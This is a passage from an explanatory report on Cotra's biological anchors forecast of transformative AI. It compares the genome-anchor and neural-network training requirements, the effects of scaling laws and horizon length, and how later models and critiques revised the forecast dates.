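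These shortcuts hurt performance. When Jolicoeur-Martineau followed only the final steps of each round, TRM's Sudoku score dropped from 87.4% to 56.5%. In the language models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained, following only the last few repetitions lowered the exponent from 0.46 to 0.38. Frequent feedback makes up for some of this loss on puzzles with a known answer, but it would be harder to provide for tasks that take years to judge.

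Repetition can also make training unstable. Huginn's first training run stalled because repeated mixing gave every token the same internal state. In the second, the model learned to ignore the results of earlier repetitions, so 32 repetitions worked no better than one. The third succeeded after the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and changed how they rescaled the state. When Glass and colleagues retrained TRM on Sudoku, its accuracy on new puzzles peaked at 88% and then fell to 77%, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. Their simplified version of TRM avoided this drop.

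Prairie and colleagues traced one kind of failure to how a looped model carries its state forward. In a simplified version, each repetition multiplies the state by some factor. A factor of 1.01 is harmless over 32 repetitions, but over 1,000 it makes the state about 20,000 times larger. They kept the factor below 1, and their model trained at settings where earlier designs had failed. However, with a factor of 0.99, almost nothing of the original state is left after 1,000 repetitions unless the other layers renew it. A compact model that relied on looping alone would have to avoid both problems over about 2 million repetitions per token.

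## How does a parameter count turn into a training requirement?

Cotra turns a parameter count into a training requirement with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the running cost, in FLOP per subjective second, about 1e16 under both hypotheses.
- **H** is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per example.
- **P** is the number of parameters.
- **K × P^α** is the number of examples. The exponent α is about 0.8, and K is about 1,700 in her worked example about video games.

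With α at 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many examples. The printed formula includes only the computation needed to run the model on its examples. Training a standard language model takes about three times as much, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter, but a factor of three is small compared with the other uncertainties.

In the neural network calculation, the estimate of the brain's computing power determines both F and P, because Cotra derives P from F. If the brain does ten times as much computation as she estimates, the model takes ten times as much compute to run and needs 6.3 times as many examples, so total training compute rises about 63-fold. Under the genome anchor hypothesis, P comes from DNA, so the same error raises the total only tenfold.

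### The three horizon ranges

Cotra treats every factor of ten as equally likely within each of the three neural network horizon ranges, so the median horizon is 32 seconds for the short variant, 8.8 hours for the medium and about one year for the long.

(Her report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range. That would put the median at about 65 days, so the year she states fits a lower end of 1e6 seconds, or 1.7 weeks, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's summary.)

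She gave customer service as an example of short-horizon work. Developers would train a model on general text, then on transcripts of calls, and finally on people's ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but most of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with nearly every word. She thought models trained on short-horizon problems could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable human work, or make it much more efficient.

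As examples of long-horizon training, she imagines many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years each. Or a model might spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before anybody judged the result. Developers would have to run the model far faster than human speed, so that those years took perhaps a few hours.

### Why 400,000 times fewer parameters save so little

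The table applies the formula to the central value of each input.

| | Horizon | Examples | Total experience in subjective years | FLOP from central values | Cotra's median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short | 32 seconds | 6.5e14 | 660 million | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Neural network, medium | 8.8 hours | 6.5e14 | 650 billion | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Neural network, long | 1 year | 6.5e14 | 650 trillion | 2e38 | 1e38 |
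| Genome anchor | 5 years | 2.1e10 | 110 billion | 3e34 | 3e33 |

The genome anchor's 30,000-fold saving in examples would cut training computation by the same factor if both models had the same horizon.

However, an example that lasts five years is about 5,000 times as long as one that lasts 8.8 hours, which cancels most of the saving. The remaining saving is a factor of six at the central values, or about ten between the medians that Cotra reports. Each genome example is five million times as long as an example for the short-horizon network, so the genome anchor needs more computation than that network does.

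The two hypotheses imply the same amount of training compute when an ordinary network has a horizon of about an hour and a half. At shorter horizons, the ordinary network takes less compute to train, even though it is the larger model.

### Why the central values do not reproduce the medians

The results from central values are 2 to 20 times Cotra's medians in every row. Part of the discrepancy looks like rounding. The three neural network variants differ only in their horizons, and each horizon range is 1,000 times the previous one, so their medians should also be 1,000 times apart. Cotra's are about 3,000 times apart. Epoch AI lists different medians for the same variants (1e32, 3e34 and 1e37), which are about 300 times apart. Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would have the right spacing and fall within a factor of about three of both lists.

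With those medians, the central values would be about seven times too high for all three variants, and they are about ten times too high for the genome anchor. This is probably because Cotra combines whole probability distributions, whose medians do not generally multiply to the median of the result unless the distributions are symmetric on a logarithmic scale. One lopsided input could account for the gap.

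A factor of ten is small compared with the width of these distributions, but it is as large as the difference between the genome anchor and the medium-horizon network, so we can conclude little from which of those two is lower.

The genome anchor's distribution is somewhat narrower, partly because uncertainty about the exponent α affects it less. Its 7.5e8 parameters are within the range of models that existed in 2020, so researchers had a fair idea of how much data a model of that size needs. They had to extrapolate far beyond existing models to estimate the data needed for the neural network anchor's 3e14 parameters, and over that distance a small error in α produces a large error in the estimate.

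### What Chinchilla changed

Two years after Cotra's draft, researchers revised the scaling law used to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a larger language model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers increase model size faster than data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same pace (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*).

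DeepMind's demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It used about the same amount of training computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and outperformed it.

In Cotra's formula, α is 1 when training data grows at the same pace as parameters. If each token counts as one example, K is about 20. Her original law gives the same answer as the law with these values for a model with about 4 billion parameters, and the two diverge above and below that size.

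| | Examples under Cotra's law | Examples at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 3e14 parameters | 6.5e14 (about 2 per parameter) | 6e15 |
| Genome anchor, 7.5e8 parameters | 2.1e10 (about 29 per parameter) | 1.5e10 |
| Ratio | 30,000 | 400,000 |

The neural network hypothesis therefore needs about nine times as much training computation as before, while the genome anchor needs about 30% less. At the central horizons, the medium-horizon network now needs about 80 times as much computation as the genome anchor, up from six times. The parameter count matters more under the revised law, though this assumes that a ratio measured on text also holds for examples that last hours or years.

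Cotra's central estimate for α was 0.8, but her distribution was broad and gave substantial weight to values of 1 or more. The Chinchilla result moved her central estimate but was well within the range she had allowed for.

### Better models, later forecast

Soon after the Chinchilla result appeared, the machine-learning blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that it pushes back the date of transformative AI in Cotra's framework. The framework fixes P in advance, based on the brain's computing power, and a model of that size now needs more data, so it takes longer to become affordable. This is odd because Chinchilla showed developers how to get a better model for the same money, which should bring transformative AI closer unless data becomes scarce.

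Chinchilla was a better model than Gopher, but at a quarter of the size it was further from being brain-sized. Any discovery that favours smaller models trained for longer will make the training requirement look larger under the neural network hypothesis, even while the models people use improve.

One could respond by lowering P. If smaller models can do what researchers once expected only of larger ones, a transformative model may not need 3e14 parameters. Cotra also accounts separately for better algorithms by reducing the training requirement over time, and a result like Chinchilla might be the kind of progress she had already assumed. If so, it would be a mistake to count its effect on α but not on efficiency.

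The objection seems right about how people should use the formula. New evidence about scaling is relevant to both model size and data, and updating only one of them moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The objection matters less for the genome anchor, whose parameter count is also fixed but whose data requirement hardly changed.

### Does the scaling law carry over to reinforcement learning?

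Chinchilla was trained to predict text. Many of the long tasks Cotra had in mind would instead involve reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards, so the same α may not apply.

Researchers usually report how the best model size grows with training computation. If size grows as computation to the power a, the rest of the growth in computation goes into data, and α is (1 − a) ÷ a. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) reports values of a between about 0.4 and 0.8 in several games. Zheng and colleagues found 0.44 in Starpilot, a space shooter, and 0.43 in Craftax, a survival game. The table converts some of these values into α and shows how much data 400,000 times fewer parameters would save.

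| | a | α | Reduction in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues, Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 60 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, text | 0.73 | 0.37 | 120 |
| Cotra | 0.56 | 0.8 | 30,000 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, text | 0.50 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Starpilot | 0.44 | 1.27 | 13 million |
| Zheng and colleagues, Craftax | 0.43 | 1.33 | 27 million |

So the saving from a genome-sized model could be anything from modest to enormous. But these exponents are uncertain. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their own values literally, partly because they did not do a separate training run for each budget, which careful measurement can require. They suggest that *a* might be about 0.5 everywhere if measured well enough, but call their results inconclusive on this.

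The newer measurements have a better record of prediction. Zheng and colleagues fitted their law to small training runs and used it to predict the best model size for a run ten times larger. The prediction was 3% too high in Craftax and 31% too high in Starpilot. However, their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, and the medium-horizon requirement is about 3,000 trillion times that.

Zheng and colleagues also found an exception to this pattern. Between 3e13 and 1e15 FLOP in Craftax, a small model overtook a large one and then fell behind again. As agents were learning to enter a dungeon in this range, they stopped fighting the enemies outside. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another takes no extra capacity, so the small model benefited from seeing more data for the same computation. They doubt that one law holds for every environment.

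The multiplier K varies too. Hilton and colleagues found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a simple digit-recognition task, although the exponents were similar. They suspect Dota 2's longer horizon is part of the reason.

One of their findings is a particular problem for the compact-model reading of the genome anchor. When they compared networks that did different amounts of computation per parameter, the scaling laws agreed much better with size measured in FLOP per forward pass rather than parameters. They suggest that FLOP per forward pass may be the better measure whenever computation per parameter differs a lot between models. A compact genome model uses as many FLOP per forward pass as the ordinary network, so by this measure it would need just as many examples, each lasting five years. Training it would take about 1e39 FLOP, the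 same as training the ordinary network.

This hypothesis is based on small game-playing networks whose ratios differed by roughly a factor of ten at most, whereas the genome anchor's ratio differs from an ordinary network's by a factor of 400,000. It is still a reason to doubt the formula's assumption that the data requirement depends on P alone.

### Does a longer horizon multiply the data requirement?

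The formula multiplies by the horizon length H, so a task whose feedback takes 1,000 times as long requires 1,000 times as much computation to learn. Pablo Villalobos examined this assumption in Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years, so by the formula, learning to run a company could take up to 100 million times as much computation. He tentatively concluded that horizon length can't be used in practice to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI.

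His main reason is that the answer depends on how developers train the model. They can start with easier versions of a task, or train on something else first and transfer the skills, so that most of the training has a short horizon and only a little uses the long task. A person learning to run a company also gets plenty of feedback within days. Nobody knows how to divide such a job into shorter lessons and say how much each one matters.

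Cotra had listed several shortcuts of this kind herself:

- A model can imitate experts, or people can reward actions that they expect to turn out well. Children brush their teeth for an adult's approval long before they could notice the effect on their teeth.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then learn to produce the decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way.
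- Some skills carry over to longer tasks. A model that has really learned the rules of arithmetic on short numbers can apply them to long ones.
- Some jobs come in short episodes. A venture capitalist may study one company, decide whether to invest, and move on to the next.
- A model may need to act only at the start of an episode, after which a cheaper simulation works out the consequences.

She thought developers would need time to build the necessary tools, so horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Villalobos would keep her broad range but favor the shorter end, because researchers have already turned many long problems into short ones.

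#### The digit experiment

Hilton and colleagues tested the multiplier directly, in an artificial setting. Their model classified one handwritten digit at a time and earned a reward for each correct answer. They varied the horizon, the number of steps of reward credited to each answer, from one to 256. Later rewards did not depend on the current answer, so a longer horizon only added noise, and the model needed more examples to average it out.

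The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. At short horizons, the fixed amount makes up most of the total, so lengthening the horizon adds little data. Once the horizon is long enough, doubling it nearly doubles the data. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether realistic tasks have horizons that long.

According to a reply in the online discussion *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, this result, taken alone, lowers the training requirement compared with a plain multiplier. But the experiment gave a reward at every step, while a model working on a long task may wait a long time for any reward, which could push the requirement back up.

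#### Long tasks in 2025 and 2026

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when rewards are scarce. It chained school maths problems together so that each answer was needed for the next problem, and rewarded a 3-billion-parameter language model only for the final answer. Before this training, the model solved 83% of single problems, 35% of chains of two, and under 4% of chains of five.

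Training the model only on chains of five did not improve its performance on long chains, because it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. The paper's analysis implies that the number of examples needed for this kind of training grows exponentially with the length of the chain, much faster than under Cotra's multiplier. Starting with single problems and adding one link at a time worked better. With 200 problems at each length, accuracy rose from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Training on a random mixture of lengths, with the same total computation, did not produce a similar improvement.

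So the same task can be practically impossible to learn with one method and feasible with another, which supports Villalobos's objection. The successful method used 1,000 problems, whereas Cotra's law would require about 65 billion examples for a model of that size. The comparison is uneven because the model had already learned from a huge amount of text, but this is how learning a long task can build on short training that takes little compute. The model still failed on nine out of ten chains of five.

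Other groups have reached similar conclusions with software agents. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents to plan trips and found that about 1,000 examples of mixed difficulty worked best. *KLong* (2026) calls it infeasible to train from start to end on tasks that can take more than 12 hours. Its agent first learns from long demonstrations cut into pieces, then practises under time limits that get longer at each stage. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) argues that the length of practice tasks should follow the agent's ability.

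This is good evidence that developers avoid the full training requirement of a long horizon when they can, but weaker evidence about the horizons of years that Cotra had in mind. She wanted them mainly so that training could produce a more efficient way of learning, whereas these experiments only trained existing models to carry out longer tasks.

#### Adding up the phases

Villalobos suggests keeping the formula but dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon. As a rough example of how much this matters, suppose an ordinary network with 3e14 parameters does most of its learning from one-second examples. Under Cotra's law, that phase takes about 6.5e30 FLOP. The network then practises on tasks lasting five subjective years, each of which takes about 1.6e24 FLOP.

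| Five-year attempts | FLOP for the long phase | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6e27 | 6.5e30 |
| 1 million | 1.6e30 | 8e30 |
| 1 billion | 1.6e33 | 1.6e33 |
| 21 billion (the genome anchor's number) | 3.4e34 | 3.4e34 |
| 650 trillion (one for every example) | 1e39 | 1e39 |

A million attempts would add only a quarter to the compute that the short phase requires. If developers need no more than that, the long horizon barely affects the total, and the parameter count determines most of the compute through the short examples. If they need billions, the long phase accounts for most of the compute. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, about a thousand examples were enough, but the tasks took only minutes or hours, and nobody has measured how the number grows when a task takes years.

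## How much does the choice between the hypotheses move the forecast date?

Choosing the genome anchor over the medium-horizon neural network moves Cotra's date by only one to three years. Their median training requirements differ by a factor of ten, and she expected developers to close a gap of that size in under three years. The long-horizon network needs about 30,000 times as much computation as the genome anchor and becomes affordable four to twenty years later, depending on how fast hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow.

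### How Cotra weighted the hypotheses

Cotra gave each hypothesis a probability of being right about the minimum computation a transformative model would have needed with 2020 methods, then averaged their distributions using those probabilities as weights.

Before blending them, she reduced the probability of amounts of training compute that companies could already afford, since no company had trained a transformative model or even one with a massive economic effect. She ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and lowered the probability of amounts from there up to 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon network about 10%, while the genome anchor lost less than 5%.

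She then put a 10% chance on even the evolution anchor's total being too low. She thought 25% was defensible but saw no good case for 50% or more. By her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run took less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second of evolution. On a strict comparison, AlphaStar would be only as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Engineers can also improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability. If the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, her model has no transformative AI arriving this century, an assumption she calls somewhat conservative.

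She gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon network's requirement or less would be enough. She regards that hypothesis as a cautious default because it assumes familiar architectures, long experience and no shortcuts. She could see someone putting the probability near one third, but not much lower.

Within that 80%, the medium-horizon network gets the largest share, 30%, because shortcuts could plausibly shorten horizons of several months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The short-horizon network gets 20%, partly because some researchers expected prediction to account for most of the training. She gave 10% to the genome anchor, 5% to the lifetime anchor and the remaining 15% to the long-horizon network. (Epoch AI's visual summary swaps the weights of the short and long variants.)

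### From a training requirement to a year

A model becomes affordable in the first year when

FLOP per dollar × budget for the largest training run ≥ training requirement

The spreadsheet that accompanies Cotra's report starts in 2025 with 4e17 FLOP per dollar and a budget of $1 billion, which buys 4e26 FLOP. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, until a dollar buys 1e24 FLOP. The budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the leading economy's output, then grows with the economy at 3% a year.

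Better algorithms also lower the requirement. Cotra's main evidence for how fast this happens was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the 2012 model, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required halved about every 16 months. Commercial software for a type of optimisation problem improved slightly faster, halving its running time every 13 months over 21 years.

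She assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score, but nobody can measure the cost of training a transformative model until one exists. Progress might also require advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model.

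| Hypothesis | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
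| More than any of these | 10% | (no date this century) | |

Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The chance before 2030 was about 8%.

### What a gap in computation is worth in years

Forecasters often combine physical computation and better algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute. Open Philanthropy defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, so one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, a gap of n orders of magnitude takes this long to close:

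years = n ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year and actual growth at 10.7 times. An increase of one order of magnitude takes about 1.8 years at the lower rate and about one year at the higher one.

The figure of 3.6 looks too high for Cotra's model after 2025. In her spreadsheet, budgets grow by a factor of 1.41 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.32. With a requirement that halves every two years, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. The table includes all three rates.

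| Gap | Orders of magnitude | Years at 2.6× | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome anchor to medium-horizon network | 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| The same, with Chinchilla's data requirement | 1.9 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Short-horizon network to genome anchor | 2.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Genome anchor to long-horizon network | 4.5 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Parameter count alone, Cotra's scaling law | 4.5 | 10.8 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
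| Parameter count alone, Chinchilla's scaling law | 5.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 5.4 |

In the rows that vary only the parameter count, both models have the same horizon and need the same compute to run, and the genome anchor's smaller parameter count brings the forecast date forward by four to fourteen years. In Cotra's forecast, the genome anchor's longer horizon offsets much of this difference.

#### When growth slows

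Constant growth is a simplification, and it is least accurate for the hypotheses that require the most compute. Budgets can't keep doubling once they reach 1% of the economy, and better algorithms can reduce each compute requirement only so far.

The next table shows estimates of when each median requirement becomes affordable. The estimates for Cotra's rates use the halving times and limits above, and cap the budget at 1% of US output, which was about $21 trillion in 2020. The estimates for Epoch AI's rates assume that physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year from the same 4e26 FLOP in 2025, and that the requirement falls to a third of its previous level every year from 2020, with no limits on either.

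| | Cotra's rates, with limits | Epoch AI's rates, without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon network | about 2035 | about 2027 |
| Genome anchor | about 2042 | about 2029 |
| Medium-horizon network | about 2044 | about 2030 |
| Long-horizon network | about 2063 | about 2034 |

These dates are only illustrations, because they use just the middle of each distribution. Cotra's own curves also flatten gradually as they approach their limits.

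Under Cotra's assumptions, the long-horizon network becomes affordable about 20 years after the genome anchor. This gap is longer than the constant-growth formula gives at any of the three rates, because growth in affordable compute slows. Budgets reach their cap by the early 2040s, and from the late 2040s algorithms can't reduce the long-horizon requirement any further. After that, only falling hardware prices narrow the gap, and each order of magnitude takes about seven and a half years.

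The tenfold gap between the genome anchor and the medium-horizon network shrinks over time, because Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the medium-horizon network's compute requirement every two years and the genome anchor's every three. At those rates, the gap would close by about 2040, when each model would need about 3e31 FLOP.

Choosing the medium-horizon neural network hypothesis instead of the genome anchor moves the forecast date by one or two years. Switching from Cotra's rates to Epoch AI's moves the genome anchor's date by about 13 years.

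The faster rates don't fit with Cotra's limits, because threefold progress each year from 2020 would use up a 1,000-fold reduction in just over six years. If algorithms could not improve further after that, the genome anchor would become affordable in about 2032 and the medium-horizon network in about 2034.

The genome anchor also has only a 10% weight in the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that discarding every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes the result, because the anchors that require less compute and those that require more roughly cancel out.

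### How the forecast changed after 2020

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to more thinking and conversations, and less to events in the world.

In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson published a model that adds a feedback loop. As AI takes over part of the work of designing chips and algorithms, progress speeds up, which leads to AI that can take over more of the work. Investment also rises once companies see how much money advanced AI could make. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

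#### The 2025 report card

In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's model against data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses his comparison to explain Cotra's late date as well. It finds that both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but that both ignored developers' tendency to train their largest models for longer. It attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which they expected to improve efficiency by about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves by 200% a year, which means it triples.

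Its explanation is that the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the task. By 2019, matching a 2012 image classifier was easy and few improvements were left to find, whereas researchers at the frontier still had many. Cotra assumed slower progress than her data showed, which made the error worse but wasn't the main cause. Even the halving every 16 months in her data is a factor of only about 1.7 a year, far below three.

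Epoch AI's figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of data points and the effects of better algorithms are hard to separate from those of better training data.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives artificial general intelligence in 2030. But Crox's calculation also required lowering the computation needed to train AI that could automate the whole economy, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

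| Change to Davidson's model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of Crox's scenarios, most with slower growth ahead | 2030 |

The training requirement still affects the forecast date substantially. Cutting it by nearly four orders of magnitude brought the date forward by eight years at the original growth rates and by six at the faster ones. That cut is almost as large as the gap between the genome anchor and the long-horizon network.

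Crox based his lower requirement on the abilities of existing AI systems, not on brains or genomes. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that developers had used about 1e27 effective FLOP to train them. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% automation to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Extrapolating along that curve from 2.5% gives 2e32 effective FLOP.

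The weak part of this method is its starting point of 2.5%, which Crox says is hard to ground in evidence. He considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His most aggressive scenario starts at 10%, needs fewer orders of magnitude to reach full automation, and gets there by the end of 2026. His conservative scenario starts at 1%, adds a serious slowdown in hardware and algorithms, and gets there in the mid-2030s.

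#### Other people's inputs

People who accept the structure of Cotra's model can still get very different dates from it. Kokotajlo recalls that when her spreadsheet came out, he replaced each input with the value he thought most likely and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

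The Forecasting Research Institute collected a more independent set of inputs from superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They could update their answers until 31 October 2022. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their medians with Cotra's assumptions about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. For hardware, it converts their forecast price for a given amount of computing power at the end of 2024 into FLOP per dollar and compares the result with Cotra's value for 2025.

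Of these inputs, the rate at which spending doubles affects the date most. One reviewer who reran the model mostly ignored the superforecasters' spending forecasts for 2024 and 2030 because they looked so wrong to him. Their answers on algorithms are not much help either. The tournament asked how much more efficiently developers would train image classifiers by 2024 and 2030. Extrapolating from that to the cost of transformative AI over the rest of the century is a large leap, and image classification is also the kind of task that misled Cotra.

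Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single fixed values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, even though it represents the training requirement as a wide distribution. This makes the forecast look more certain than it should. A range of growth rates would probably have given more weight to dates around 2030, and would have shown Cotra that her least researched input was among the most important.

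### Do biological quantities tell us anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that machines and brains use resources so differently that matching them on one quantity gives no information about when AI will arrive. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers first supply a computer with 20 watts. On this view, a synapse count or a genome's length in bytes is no more useful for forecasting.

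He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find some. He gave few dates of his own, though *Biological Anchors* mentions a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

Earlier forecasts give his scepticism some support. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then changed this to 2040 in 1999. He had relied on the brain's computing power alone. But in about 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used much the same method to predict the late 2020s. That is closer to many current forecasts than Cotra's 2052 is, though Kurzweil and Legg may have been lucky.

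In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says that most of the critique targets assumptions Cotra's report does not make about how people will develop transformative AI and how closely the date follows from the computation estimates. He uses the estimates as a bound, arguing that developers may start this century with too little computation to run a brain-sized model and end it with enough to meet even quite conservative estimates of the training requirement. If one of those estimates is at least as high as the true requirement, transformative AI is likely this century even without new methods, and new methods would only bring it forward.

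This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it makes the exact parameter count less important. An upper limit should rest on the most demanding hypothesis that someone finds credible, such as the long-horizon network or the evolution anchor. The genome anchor requires less compute than either, so it does little to set that limit. An upper limit also doesn't show whether to prepare for 2030 or 2050.

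The bound also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model is mostly a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, will continue. If it does, developers eventually get enough computation for almost any anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that the model is still useful because it calculates when this happens, and that AI now seems likely to arrive before the trend breaks down. That answers the objection for the anchors that require less computation, but the long-horizon and evolution anchors depend on computation getting cheaper for decades more.

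Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky has proved entirely right. As of early 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found no shift in methods as large as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Progress had mostly followed predictable trends in computation, with one notable change around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computation on each answer. But the paper judges Yudkowsky's argument for dates before 2050 basically right, because he allowed that either existing methods or new ones could succeed early.

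Karnofsky's bound hasn't been refuted, but six years could hardly have refuted it, because he claimed only that transformative AI is likely by some date later this century. Experience since 2020 counts against Cotra's growth rates more than against her anchors. It doesn't show that the anchors are right, because Crox reached a similar date with a training requirement not based on biology.

### What forecasters use in 2026

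Some later models still estimate how much computation it takes to train transformative AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* groups Davidson's model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, with Cotra's report. Davidson's model and GATE both use a training requirement in the style of the biological anchors.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws instead of the anchors to bound the computation needed to train a transformative model. It then combines that bound with trends in investment, hardware and algorithms, as Cotra did. With its default inputs, the model gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. These inputs extrapolate past trends and don't represent the considered view of Epoch AI's staff. A scaling law also gives the best model size for each compute budget, so forecasters don't have to fix the number of parameters in advance. This avoids nostalgebraist's objection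 about Chinchilla.

Other forecasters start from what AI can already do, so they don't need to estimate model size. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Forecasters extend the trend in task length until AI can do tasks long enough for it to transform research or the economy. Suppose AI can do a day's work and the length doubles every five months. A working month has about 21 working days, so AI would be able to do a month's work after 4.4 more doublings, or a little under two years.

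A forecast from METR's trend needs a threshold, which forecasters have to choose by judgment, much as Cotra had to choose a horizon. The choice has a limited effect while growth is this fast. At one doubling every five months, a threshold ten times as long delays the forecast date by about 17 months. Performance on test tasks may also overstate what AI can do in real jobs, so the right threshold on METR's scale could be much longer than the real projects that matter.

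The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also compares what happened with the predictions in *AI 2027*, the group's detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. It calculates that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

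In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That is a much narrower target than transformative AI as Cotra defined it, so Kokotajlo's median isn't directly comparable with hers.

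Revenue can be another sign of how fast AI is becoming useful. Crox expected the leading companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold in 2025 in his central scenario and tenfold or more in his aggressive one. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, which is closer to Cotra's economic definition than a test score is. But it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, so it is better for checking a scenario than for setting a date.

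## How do the models of 2025 and 2026 compare with the two estimates?

The largest models whose sizes are public have between half a trillion and three trillion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, they are roughly halfway between Cotra's two estimates, whose midpoint is about 470 billion. They also run on far less computation than either hypothesis assumes.

### Published sizes

Some developers release a model's weights, the files that contain its trained parameters, so anyone can count the parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

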